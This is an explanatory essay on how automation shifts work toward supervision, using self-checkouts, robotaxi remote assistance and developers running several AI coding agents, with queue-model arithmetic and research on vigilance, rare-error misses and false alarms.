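It's less clear that self-checkout displaces many workers. Andrews interviewed 15 managers at seven stores, and those who handled schedules said hours had stayed about the same. One said he would "literally hire twenty cashiers tomorrow" if he could. Nationally, employment in food shops fell in 2000–2004 and 2008–2010, periods that included recessions, and recovered afterwards. But in the Brookings article, a retail manager said the machines had eliminated four jobs, and a cashier said they had cut her store's hours and staff.

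These accounts can all be true of different shops. Andrews's stores belonged to one unionised chain, whose contract limited the use of such technology, and managers have a reason to play down job losses. Steady employment also doesn't show how many people the stores would have hired without the machines. Self-checkout therefore fits the "so-so" half of the definition well, but it fits the displacement half only in some shops. Where staff hours really didn't fall, the shop gained little or nothing, and its employees' jobs changed.

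### Petrol stations and telephone exchanges

Petrol stations went through a similar change earlier, and the evidence on them is much better. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used US census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992. The share of stations with at least some self-service pumps rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1997. By their preferred estimate, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three with self-service. Their other estimates of the reduction range from about a sixth to a half.

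Even at a petrol pump, where the task is simple and repetitive, most of the attendants' work remained. Drivers took over the rest and got cheaper petrol in return. Converting a typical pump to self-service cost a station between $5,740 and $10,740 a year in lost full-service charges but saved only about $1,680 in wages, so the discount was worth more than the drivers' labour. Basker and colleagues think stations had been charging a large premium to drivers who didn't want to fill their own tanks. Supermarkets usually charge the same at staffed and self-service tills. One customer in the Brookings article demanded a cashier's discount card because he had scanned his own shopping.

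Self-service petrol also meant that stations didn't have to pay pump attendants to wait between cars, because drivers worked the pumps themselves. Self-service checkouts presumably offer some of the same saving. But the usual measure of productivity, sales per employee, exaggerates the gain because it leaves out the customer's labour.

The attendants' work also changed in other ways. They used to check oil and belts and repair flat tyres. Newer cars needed fewer oil changes and had warning lights, and self-service stations were more likely to have a convenience store and less likely to have a repair shop. The remaining jobs probably needed less mechanical knowledge and more time behind a till, a change much like the inventory clerk's. Basker and colleagues didn't measure skill, however.

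Automation took over nearly all of telephone operators' work. Until the 1920s, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers enter the number themselves, and machinery at the exchange made the connection. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared young women's work before and after American cities switched to dialling. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after the switch. Operating had provided about 2% of this group's jobs.

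Feigenbaum and Gross then used family-tree records to follow individual women between censuses, even after they married and changed their names. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be working than similar operators elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry, but older operators in particular tended to leave the workforce.

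Younger women who had never been operators did better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because jobs grew in secretarial work and food service. Most of the secretarial growth was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities dominated by manufacturing and during the Depression, so it seems to have depended on demand for these workers from other employers.

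Autor and Thompson list telephone operators among four occupations that don't fit their model, which assumes that some work always remains for people. Dial exchanges left operators with very few tasks, too few to keep many people employed however much skill those tasks took.

### Bank tellers and translators

People who are optimistic about automation often cite bank tellers. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen showed that cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Together, these changes imply about 93 urban tellers for every 100 before, compared with 65 if the number of branches had stayed the same. Nationwide, the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

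Bessen also pointed out that tellers came to spend less time counting out cash and more time dealing with customers and selling them financial products. Tellers who were good at this became more valuable to the bank. The change resembles the attendant's move from scanning to service.

Tellers' gains didn't last, and by 2023 the United States had only about 350,000 tellers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but online and phone banking removed much of the reason to visit a branch, and banks were closing branches. Tellers' new sales skills couldn't protect their jobs from these closures, because they had kept those jobs only as long as banks wanted more branches.

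Translators' work is closer to overseeing AI. Many now do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. They still need to know both languages to do this well, because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. On Autor and Thompson's account, translators should become better paid if machines take over the routine sentences and leave the difficult ones.

The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets with higher and lower use of Google Translate. For each additional percentage point of use, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 points lower, and they estimate that the United States had about 28,000 fewer translation jobs by 2023 as a result. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative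 AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been keener to answer, so the survey is better evidence that translators have lost work and income than of how many have.

One explanation is that the expert part of translating is valuable only to clients who want it. Many clients find the machine's draft good enough, or can't tell whether it is. Others pay for a quick correction at a lower rate per word. Translating properly still takes scarce skill, but fewer clients pay for it.

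### What separates the good cases from the bad

Demand accounts for much of the difference in job numbers. When branches became cheaper, banks opened more of them, which kept tellers employed for decades. Telephone use was also growing, but the new exchanges needed hardly any operators for the extra calls, so the growth didn't preserve their jobs. Growing demand helps workers in an automated job only if each additional sale still needs some of their time.

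Pay is more closely tied to whether the remaining work needs scarce skill. Accounting clerks gained because firms needed their judgement and relatively few people had it. Petrol attendants who moved to a shop till probably lost out because many people could do that work. The example of translators shows that difficulty isn't enough, because customers also have to be willing to pay for the difficult part.

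Averages can also hide what happened to the workers who held the jobs before automation. Most of the young women who became secretaries had not lost jobs at the switchboard. Likewise, the rise in average pay for accounting clerks doesn't reflect what happened to bookkeepers who didn't qualify for the new version of the job, because they are no longer counted. A forecast that AI will create better jobs could be correct even if the present workers don't get them.

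### What AI has done so far

The clearest sign of a change in 2025 was in young workers' employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from a large American payroll company, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

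This looks like the office that automated its typing. Beginners tend to do the simpler tasks, so an AI system that takes over those tasks makes the job harder to enter, while experienced staff keep theirs. The model predicts that experienced workers should earn more, but pay had hardly moved. It may be too early to see an increase, or employers may be keeping the gain. Some of the fall could have other causes, such as technology firms having hired too many people during the pandemic, although the researchers tried to allow for shocks that hit whole firms.

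In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish records to study 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found almost no effect on pay or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT, and ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. But 8.4% of workers had new tasks because of chatbots. Some of these workers didn't use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Oversight work was therefore being added to existing jobs before it had any visible effect on pay.

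Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July review of the field as a whole, that people who work with AI should concentrate on specifying tasks and checking results. They find support for this shift in experiments, but describe it as "barely visible in field labor-market data". Labour statistics lag behind the technology, and most of these figures date from when fewer people could hand an agent a whole day's work. In the surveys they cite, 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier.

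Reviewing AI output could still become a well-paid occupation. Research by Autor and others, summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, finds that new kinds of work pay a premium when few people have the expertise for them. Employers also influence this, because they can build specialised jobs around the expert tasks or use automation to open a job to more people, according to MIT Sloan's summary of Autor and Thompson's research. An insurer that wants someone to catch its software's mistakes in disputed claims needs the specialised job, and will have to pay more for it than for a clerk who only approves the software's decisions.

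## How many machines or AI agents one person can supervise

An employer who pays for a good supervisor will want that person to cover as much work as possible. The supervision ratio is the number of machines, vehicles or AI agents that one person oversees at once. A shop's savings from self-checkout depend heavily on this ratio. If one attendant watches nine machines instead of three, the shop pays a third of the wages per machine, but customers wait longer for help and the attendant has less time to watch each machine.

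### What 6,170 attendants reported

The best evidence on the ratio of machines to attendants in shops comes from ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), a survey run by Adrian Beck of the University of Leicester. Nine large retailers, mostly grocers in Europe, the United States and Australia, invited their attendants to complete it online, and 6,170 did. Of these, 59% usually worked alone. The table compares the number of machines these lone attendants watched with the number all respondents thought they could manage effectively.

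| Machines per person | Lone attendants who watch this many | All attendants who think they can manage this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 28% | 53% |
| 5–6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7–8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

Among attendants working alone, 38% watched seven or more machines, although only 16% of attendants thought one person should watch that many. Overall, 37% of attendants felt able to monitor all their machines, 38% felt able to do so only when the shop was quiet, and 25% didn't feel able to at all. Of those with one to four machines, 47% felt able to monitor them all, compared with 26% of those with nine or more.

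Even in the group with the fewest machines, more than half of attendants could not always cope. The ratio of machines to attendants doesn't account for how many customers use each machine or how often they need help. Age checks came up "many times an hour" for 62% of attendants, security tags for 59% and weight alerts, some of them false alarms, for 56%. An attendant could find four machines in a shop that sells a lot of wine harder to supervise than eight in a sandwich shop, because wine requires age checks.

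Training seems to matter about as much as the number of machines. Of the attendants who had received some, 42% felt able to monitor all their customers, compared with 24% of those who hadn't or weren't sure. Among those with a day or more of training, 53% felt able to cope, compared with 35% of those with only an hour or so. Shops have nevertheless cut training. When ECR Retail Loss surveyed attendants in 2011, two-thirds reported at least a day of it. In 2022, only 28% of those with any training had that much, and 35% had about an hour. The drop is large, though the two surveys may not have covered the same retailers.

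About a third of attendants (32%) said that violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly in their self-checkout area, and 11% said it never happened. Attendants with more machines reported it more often. ECR Retail Loss suggests that customers get frustrated while they wait and take it out on the attendant. Attendants with more machines also meet more customers, which could explain part of the pattern even if each customer is equally likely to be abusive.

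The other results are also hard to read as cause and effect. People who only helped out at busy times were less likely to have had training, and they would find the job harder anyway because they never do it when it's quiet. A retailer that trains its staff well may also buy better machines. And about half the responses (3,072 of 6,170) came from a single retailer.

Everseen, which sells camera systems that look for unscanned goods, helped fund the research. Attendants gave high ratings to alerts for unscanned goods, which suits Everseen. But when they had to choose the most effective change, 37% chose more staff and only 16% chose better-designed machines. Everseen had no obvious reason to want that answer, but attendants did, because more colleagues would make their shifts easier.

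### Understaffing and rude customers

ECR's survey covered only people who attend self-checkouts, so it can't show whether shops without the machines are better staffed. For the Shift Project, a research group at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, Eom and Schneider surveyed workers in workplaces with and without self-checkout. They asked how often there weren't enough staff to get all the work done. In workplaces with self-checkout, 61% said "always" or "often", compared with 52% in those without it. The shares who said "always" were 29% and 23%.

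Workers in workplaces that were always understaffed reported worse treatment by customers. Of these workers, 25% said customers often or always bullied them, and 26% said customers rarely or never treated them with respect. In other workplaces, the figures were 11% and 12%.

Self-checkout itself had a much weaker association with bullying. Workers whose workplaces had the machines were 12% more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them, and 14% more likely to say that customers rarely or never respected them. These are relative increases, so even from a starting figure as high as 25%, a 12% increase would add only three percentage points.

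Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout "often leads to understaffed workplaces", and so to more bullying. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider described customers taking out their frustration with the machines on the nearest worker. Both claims are plausible, and the percentages are adjusted for workers' age, education, pay, schedules and union cover. But they list no adjustment for how busy the store is. A store may also install machines because it can't find enough cashiers, in which case the understaffing came first.

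Reported understaffing also differed far more between companies than the difference associated with self-checkout. At the grocer Trader Joe's, 3% of workers said their store was always understaffed, compared with 47% at the pharmacy chain CVS. Companies that keep staffing low may also be more likely to use self-checkout. Neither survey followed the same stores before and after they changed their staffing or machines. A chain could get a better answer by randomly assigning some stores four machines per attendant and others eight.

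### Why waits grow faster than the number of machines

Some of the effect of giving each worker more machines to supervise follows from arithmetic alone. A standard mathematical model of one worker looking after several machines is the finite-source queue, or "machine repairman" model. The source is finite because only a fixed number of machines can need help, and a machine that is already waiting can't join the queue again.

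Suppose that one attendant looks after N machines. Each machine runs for T minutes on average after its last problem was solved, and then needs help that takes s minutes on average. Let r stand for s ÷ T. If the times vary at random in the standard way (an exponential distribution) and the machines need help independently of each other, the share of time in which the attendant has nothing to fix is

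P₀ = 1 ÷ [1 + Nr + N(N − 1)r² + … + N!rᴺ]

and the average wait before help begins is

W = Ns ÷ (1 − P₀) − T − s

The second formula follows from the share of time the attendant is busy, 1 − P₀. The attendant solves (1 − P₀) ÷ s problems a minute, so each of the N machines gets help once every Ns ÷ (1 − P₀) minutes. The machine runs normally for T of those minutes and the attendant spends s minutes fixing it, so the customer waits for the rest.

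Suppose each machine needs help on average ten minutes after its last problem was solved, and helping takes one minute. With three machines, the sum in the square brackets is 1 + 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.006 = 1.366, so the attendant is free 73% of the time and busy 27%. The average wait is 3 ÷ 0.268 − 11, or about 0.2 minutes. The numbers are invented, but they would give the attendant between 16 and 44 calls an hour, which fits the frequent alerts in ECR's survey.

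| | 3 machines | 6 machines | 9 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the attendant is busy | 27% | 52% | 73% |
| Chance that a customer who needs help finds the attendant busy | 18% | 44% | 66% |
| Average wait | 12 seconds | 38 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Time left to watch each machine, per minute | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

Tripling the number of machines makes the average wait seven times as long. Each customer may ask for help no more often, but more of them ask while the attendant is with someone else. The model also supports the complaint of Lisa, the Los Angeles cashier. Moving from her side with four machines to the side with six doubles the average wait, from 19 seconds to 38.

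The last row matters more for theft. An attendant with nine machines is free for a quarter of the time, but that leaves only about two seconds per machine in each minute. An employer who sets the number of machines per attendant by how quickly alerts get answered will therefore tend to set it too high for attendants to notice problems that trigger no alert.

Real attendants probably do worse than those in the model, who walk between machines instantly, never tire and have no other duties. Age checks may take ten seconds and arguments several minutes, and mixing short and long jobs makes waits longer. Customers in the model also wait patiently, but in practice some give up or walk out. Some laws cap the number of machines per attendant, but the same cap will be generous in one shop and tight in another.

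Customers wait much less when attendants share machines. If two attendants look after twelve machines together instead of taking six each, the ratio stays the same but the average wait falls from 38 seconds to 15, because neither attendant stands idle while a customer on the other side waits. Most attendants in ECR's survey, however, worked alone.

### Robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis have much higher ratios, partly because their staff share the work in this way. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person in an office who answers it or suggests what to do. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American service, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant on duty and, at 400,000 rides a week,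 about 34 rides an hour.

The ratio has been rising in China too. WeRide (2026), a Chinese operator, told investors in March that it had gone from ten vehicles per remote assistant in 2024 to 40, "making labor cost marginal". On its next earnings call, in May, WeRide (2026) repeated the figure and said its services abroad had not yet reached 40.

These ratios aren't directly comparable with an attendant's. Waymo's assistants respond only when a car sends a request, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. So they do the part of the attendant's job that begins with an alert, and nobody expects them to notice problems the car hasn't detected. Some of the cars in Waymo's fleet are also off the road at any given moment.

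We also can't tell much about workload from the number of cars per assistant unless we know how often the cars need help. Suppose each request takes a minute. An assistant with 43 cars would have no free time if each car requested help once every 43 minutes, and plenty if each did so once a day. When WeRide went from ten vehicles per person to 40, the work per person stayed the same only if each vehicle needed a quarter as much of an assistant's time as before. Better software could have achieved that, or the assistants may be busier. WeRide presented the change to investors as a saving, so it is good evidence about costs but not about safety.

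Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American operators how often remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Markey wants federal rules for remote assistance, so his office has an interest in presenting the refusals as a scandal. But without this number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one assistant for 43 cars is cautious or reckless.

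The number of cars one assistant can supervise also depends on the kind of help they give. At Tesla, assistants can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which presumably occupies one person with one car until they finish. Most of the other companies said their assistants only advise. Advice is quicker, but it can be wrong. All the companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

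### When every car asks at once

The queue model assumes that machines need help independently of one another. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars met hundreds of dark traffic lights at the same time. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

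SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes during the blackout, and that people had to retrieve them in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency staff also had trouble getting through to Waymo, and once waited almost an hour.

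A rough calculation shows why a ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail badly when many machines need help at once. If 1,500 cars ask for help together and 70 assistants are on duty, as in February, each assistant has about 21 requests. If each request takes a minute, the last cars wait 20 minutes, even if every assistant was free at the start and no car asks again at the next junction. In the self-checkout example with nine machines, the average wait rises from 83 seconds when the machines need help independently to four minutes when all nine stop together.

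Each request can also take longer in an emergency. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS. To clear such a jam, assistants may have to free particular cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's main remedy, however, was a software change that gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed without asking as often. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its hotline staff's training and how it decides which problems to deal with first. At a hearing in March, its representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or to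 say when it would be able to respond faster.

Waymo had introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution", so it shortened the queue of requests partly by removing human checks. That may well be the right decision if the assistants nearly always agreed with the cars, but Waymo's post includes no figure for how often they disagreed.

Wuhan had a case similar to San Francisco's on March 31, 2026, when more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). China then paused approvals for additional driverless vehicles. To be ready for such days, a company needs many more people than its average workload would justify, or a way to call them in quickly. Both are hard to reconcile with making labour costs marginal.

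### Several AI agents at once

Programmers who work with AI agents have begun to run several at the same time, usually to avoid waiting for one to finish. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of this method within their own research organisation at Microsoft. Three agents at once was the most common number, reported by eight of the 14. Most people worked with two to four, and the most anyone had run in ordinary sessions was eight. One person had also given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

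The time it takes to check each agent's work explains much of the difference between three agents and 43 cars. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who concentrates can read 20 to 40. At those speeds, the code an agent writes in ten continuous minutes would take at least 35 minutes to read. In practice, agents spend much of their time searching files and running tests, and developers skim the code.

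We can put more generous numbers into the queue model by assuming that an agent works for ten minutes on average and the developer then needs five minutes to review the result and assign the next task.

| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Average wait for review | Pieces of work reviewed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | None | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 min 40 s | 7.2 |
| 3 | 79% | 4 min | 9.5 |
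| 6 | 99% | 15 min 22 s | 11.9 |

Going from three agents to six increases the finished work by only about a quarter, because the developer can review at most 12 pieces an hour. It also takes up nearly all of the developer's free time. With six agents, the developer can get more done only by reviewing each piece faster, which usually means less carefully. One person Long and colleagues interviewed, who ran five or six agents, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

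An AI agent waiting for help doesn't get angry like a shopper or block an ambulance like a robotaxi. This makes it less dangerous for one person to supervise many agents, but it also makes delays easy to miss. The developers most consistently missed requests for clarification and error messages, and would find out later that an agent had been stuck. They also had to keep agents from interfering with each other, as the robotaxis had done when they blocked one another. Most divided the work so that no two agents touched the same code. One found that when the work overlapped, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

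Better tools can raise the number of agents one person can supervise. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps plan tasks, records what each agent has done and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried to complete six small programming tasks in 20 minutes with it and six without it. The peak number of agents they ran at once averaged 3.25 with the dashboard and 2.31 without it, and they finished 63% more tasks per minute with it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents, or more successful at redirecting them.

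The experiment also left out most of the checking. Nobody had to review the code or merge it into a larger program, which are the slowest parts of the job in the calculation above. So although the dashboard helped people keep more agents busy, it may not have changed how many agents' work they could properly check.

### Whether it is tiring

Many developers find this supervision hard even though they like the agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. 83% said that agents reduced their workload, and 72% said that agents made coding more enjoyable. But half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), followed by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%).

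These answers are compatible. Developers, like the accounting clerks, are left mostly with work that takes judgement, so a job can take fewer hours and still be more tiring per hour.

The evidence that switching between agents causes mental fatigue is weaker. One developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot* said that switching between features would leave your brain "fried quickly", and another called the work "a little more tiring". Fourteen of the 16 people in the experiment had found switching between agents mentally taxing before they took part. These are small groups from one company, and their reports of how demanding the work felt don't measure how many mistakes people make when they are tired. The test also lasted only 20 minutes, so it doesn't show how well someone would supervise three agents after six hours.

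Shops at least break up the work. Nearly half of the attendants in ECR Retail Loss's survey supervised the machines for two to three hours before taking a break or moving to another task, and another fifth did so for less time. An office worker whose whole job is reviewing AI output gets similar breaks or changes of task only if the employer plans for them.

Developers have also started handing some supervision to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had agents review code first and looked at it themselves only after several rounds. One used models from different companies to check each other's work, reasoning that each model had its own blind spots. Another ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

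In the queue model, having agents review other agents' work reduces how often each agent needs a person and how long each human review takes, so one person can supervise more agents. It works best if the reviewing agents make different mistakes from the agents they check. The person then sees mainly what the reviewers flag. If all the reviewers miss an error, the person gets no warning of it, just as a checkout attendant gets no warning of an unscanned bottle left in a trolley.

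## Whether a person watching notices the errors

A lower supervision ratio gives each worker more time to look for errors, but they may still miss them. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that even rested, willing people miss a good deal when they have to watch for something rare. Alarms help only if people believe them. This section starts with shops because they know at least roughly how many errors nobody notices.

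### What shops lose at self-service checkouts

Nobody records the errors that attendants miss. A shop discovers them later, when it counts its stock and finds less than it should have. Retailers call the difference, which comes from theft or error, unknown loss or shrink.

Hopkins's 2026 study, commissioned by ECR Retail Loss, is the largest attempt so far to measure how much of this loss comes from self-checkout. According to the University of Leicester, store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after shops introduced the machines. At that rate, a shop that had been losing 1% of its sales would lose 1.22%. The increase includes honest mistakes, although the trade magazine The Grocer describes it as theft.

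Stores with self-checkout also lost 33% more than comparable stores without it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), although the effect varied widely between retailers and types of store. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the machines, because shoplifting may have been rising anyway and chains may put the machines in their busiest shops first. The trend since 2018 is unclear. Convenience Store reports that total losses are no higher than in 2018, while The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses have grown as a share of store sales. Both could be true if more purchases now go through the machines and shops lose less elsewhere.

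The most common error was the missed scan, which occurred in 1% to 4.8% of transactions. Customers picked the wrong item from the menu in only about 0.2%. Retailers' estimates of how much of the loss from unscanned goods was theft ranged from 6% to 80%, which suggests that they don't know. An attendant who sees an unscanned item go into a bag often can't tell whether it was theft or a mistake.

When the screen asked customers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the error without an attendant in more than 80% of cases. ECR's Colin Peacock told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of the loss. The high correction rate fits that view but doesn't prove it, because a thief also has reason to scan an item after a prompt. The 80% figure also excludes missed scans that the machine didn't detect. Convenience Store notes that most existing detection systems weren't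 built to catch people who leave after a payment fails, which is the most expensive error per incident. Unless the shop has an exit gate, the attendant has to catch them.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated the problem. He devised a test that was about as monotonous as the operators' work. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small jumps, roughly one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. Participants watched the dial for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour, or about one in every 150 movements.

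After half an hour, people's performance had fallen by about 10% to 15%, and the air force shortened its operators' shifts. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A second 2025 review, *The vigilance decrement*, reproduces curves showing similar declines from three laboratories, which each showed people about 30 signals an hour. Other researchers found that people also responded more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, and that an interruption helped.

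Many attendants supervise the machines for two to three hours at a stretch, at least as long as Mackworth's participants watched the dial. But attendants in a busy shop face constant interruptions, so boredom is probably a smaller problem for them than having too much to do. The vigilance decrement should matter more on a quiet afternoon, or for an office worker who has to follow an AI agent's activity log in case something goes wrong.

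Mackworth's double jump also lasted only an instant, so anyone whose mind had wandered missed it. An attendant likewise has only a brief chance to notice an unscanned bottle. Reviewers can look at code and contract summaries for as long as they like, which should make them easier to check, but experts miss things even in pictures they can study at leisure, especially when there is rarely anything to find.

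### Errors that hardly ever occur

North American breast screening, for example, finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A radiologist may therefore read hundreds of healthy X-rays between one cancer and the next.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital how much the rarity of cancer affects whether radiologists notice it. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the screening service's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Later, six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during routine work and 12% in the session. The session differed from routine work in other ways, and the radiologists may have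 tried harder, but laboratory experiments that held everything else constant have found the same pattern.

In one experiment, people doing an artificial version of baggage screening missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where targets appear in a tenth of the pictures or fewer. Drivers are also less likely to notice hazards that have become rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, describes the effect as stubborn.

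This is partly because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" before they have finished looking. They may also want more evidence before reporting something unusual. This caution is sensible up to a point, because a radiologist who recalled every woman with a faint shadow on her mammogram would frighten many healthy women.

Missed scans occur in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, which is rare enough to produce this effect in attendants. A good AI system's mistakes are also rare enough to produce it in the people who review them. Suppose a system makes a mistake in half of its documents and a reviewer misses 10% of the mistakes. Five bad documents in every 100 get through. The system then improves until it makes a mistake in only one document in 100, and the reviewer's miss rate rises fourfold, as it did with the luggage. Now 0.4 bad documents in every 100 get through. The client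 is much better off, but the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes instead of 90%. An employer who measured the reviewer's accuracy while the system was still poor would now overestimate how much protection the review provides.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

An alarm should help with both problems, because boredom doesn't affect it and it shows the attendant where to look. But shops have had trouble making alarms accurate. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkout* explains that weight checks can stop many honest customers, particularly if the list of product weights is out of date. Early camera systems often raised false alarms and also missed real errors. Their makers claim newer versions are much better.

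Even a fairly accurate alarm will give mostly false alerts if errors are rare. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 transactions contain a missed scan. An alarm that catches 80% of these and also goes off in 10% of the 970 clean transactions will give the attendant 24 real alerts and 97 false ones, so only about one alert in five is real.

The next table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest rates of missed scans in Hopkins's study. All the calculations use an assumed figure for the alarm's accuracy.

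| Per 1,000 transactions | 1% have a missed scan | 3% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions with a missed scan | 10 | 30 | 48 |
| Real alerts | 8 | 24 | 38 |
| False alerts | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7% | 20% | 29% |
| Missed scans without any alert | 2 | 6 | 10 |

In the middle column, an attendant who clears every alert without looking is right four times out of five. After a few weeks, many people would stop checking, particularly with a queue waiting and a customer who resents the interruption. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. If the attendant properly investigates only half of the alerts, the shop catches 12 of the 30 missed scans, even though the maker's claim that the alarm detects 80% of them is still true.

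For half of the alerts to be real at the 3% rate, the alarm would have to go off in only about 2.5% of clean transactions instead of 10%. A shop can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but the alarm will then miss more real errors.

On-screen prompts can lower the share of the attendant's alerts that are real. Suppose the machine asks the customer first and calls the attendant only if the customer doesn't rescan anything. Customers fix about 19 of the 24 real errors themselves, which is good for the shop. The 97 customers who did nothing wrong have nothing to fix, so the machine would still call the attendant to them, and about five of the remaining 102 alerts would be real. Those five are also the most likely to be theft, so the attendant would approach many innocent people and occasionally a thief. A better design would let most customers confirm that they had scanned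 everything, but some thieves would confirm it too.

Computer security has the same difficulty. Analysts who defend a company's network review lists of automatic alerts, most of which are false, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. Studies of browser warnings suggest that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

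### Checking a sample

Shops that let customers scan goods in the aisles often rely on spot checks instead of alarms. An employee rescans a few items from the trolley and compares them with the bill. This is much faster than rescanning everything but finds far fewer errors.

If one of the 30 items in a trolley is unscanned and the employee rescans five at random, the chance of finding it is 5 ÷ 30, or 17%. With three unscanned items, the chance that all five rescanned items are fine is

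(27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) = 0.57

The chance of finding at least one of the three is therefore 43%. If only one item were unscanned, an employee would have to rescan 27 of the 30 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

ECR Retail Loss's *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) compared partial and full rescans of shoppers' trolleys in real shops. Employees found an error in 2.88% of trolleys in 17 million partial rescans, and in 43.4% of trolleys in 20,000 full rescans. Estimated losses were 0.31% of scan-and-go sales based on the partial rescans and 4.68% based on the full ones.

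The small samples can't easily explain the whole gap. If 43.4% of trolleys contained one error each and employees found it 17% of the time, they would have reported errors in about 7% of trolleys, more than twice as many as they did. They may have checked fewer than five items in 30, taken whatever was on top, or preferred not to search a customer's bags too thoroughly. The comparison is also imperfect because all the full rescans came from a single company, whose customers may have been unusually careless. ECR discloses that the checkout maker NCR gave the study a research grant, but NCR had no obvious interest in a finding that customers' scanning causes large losses.

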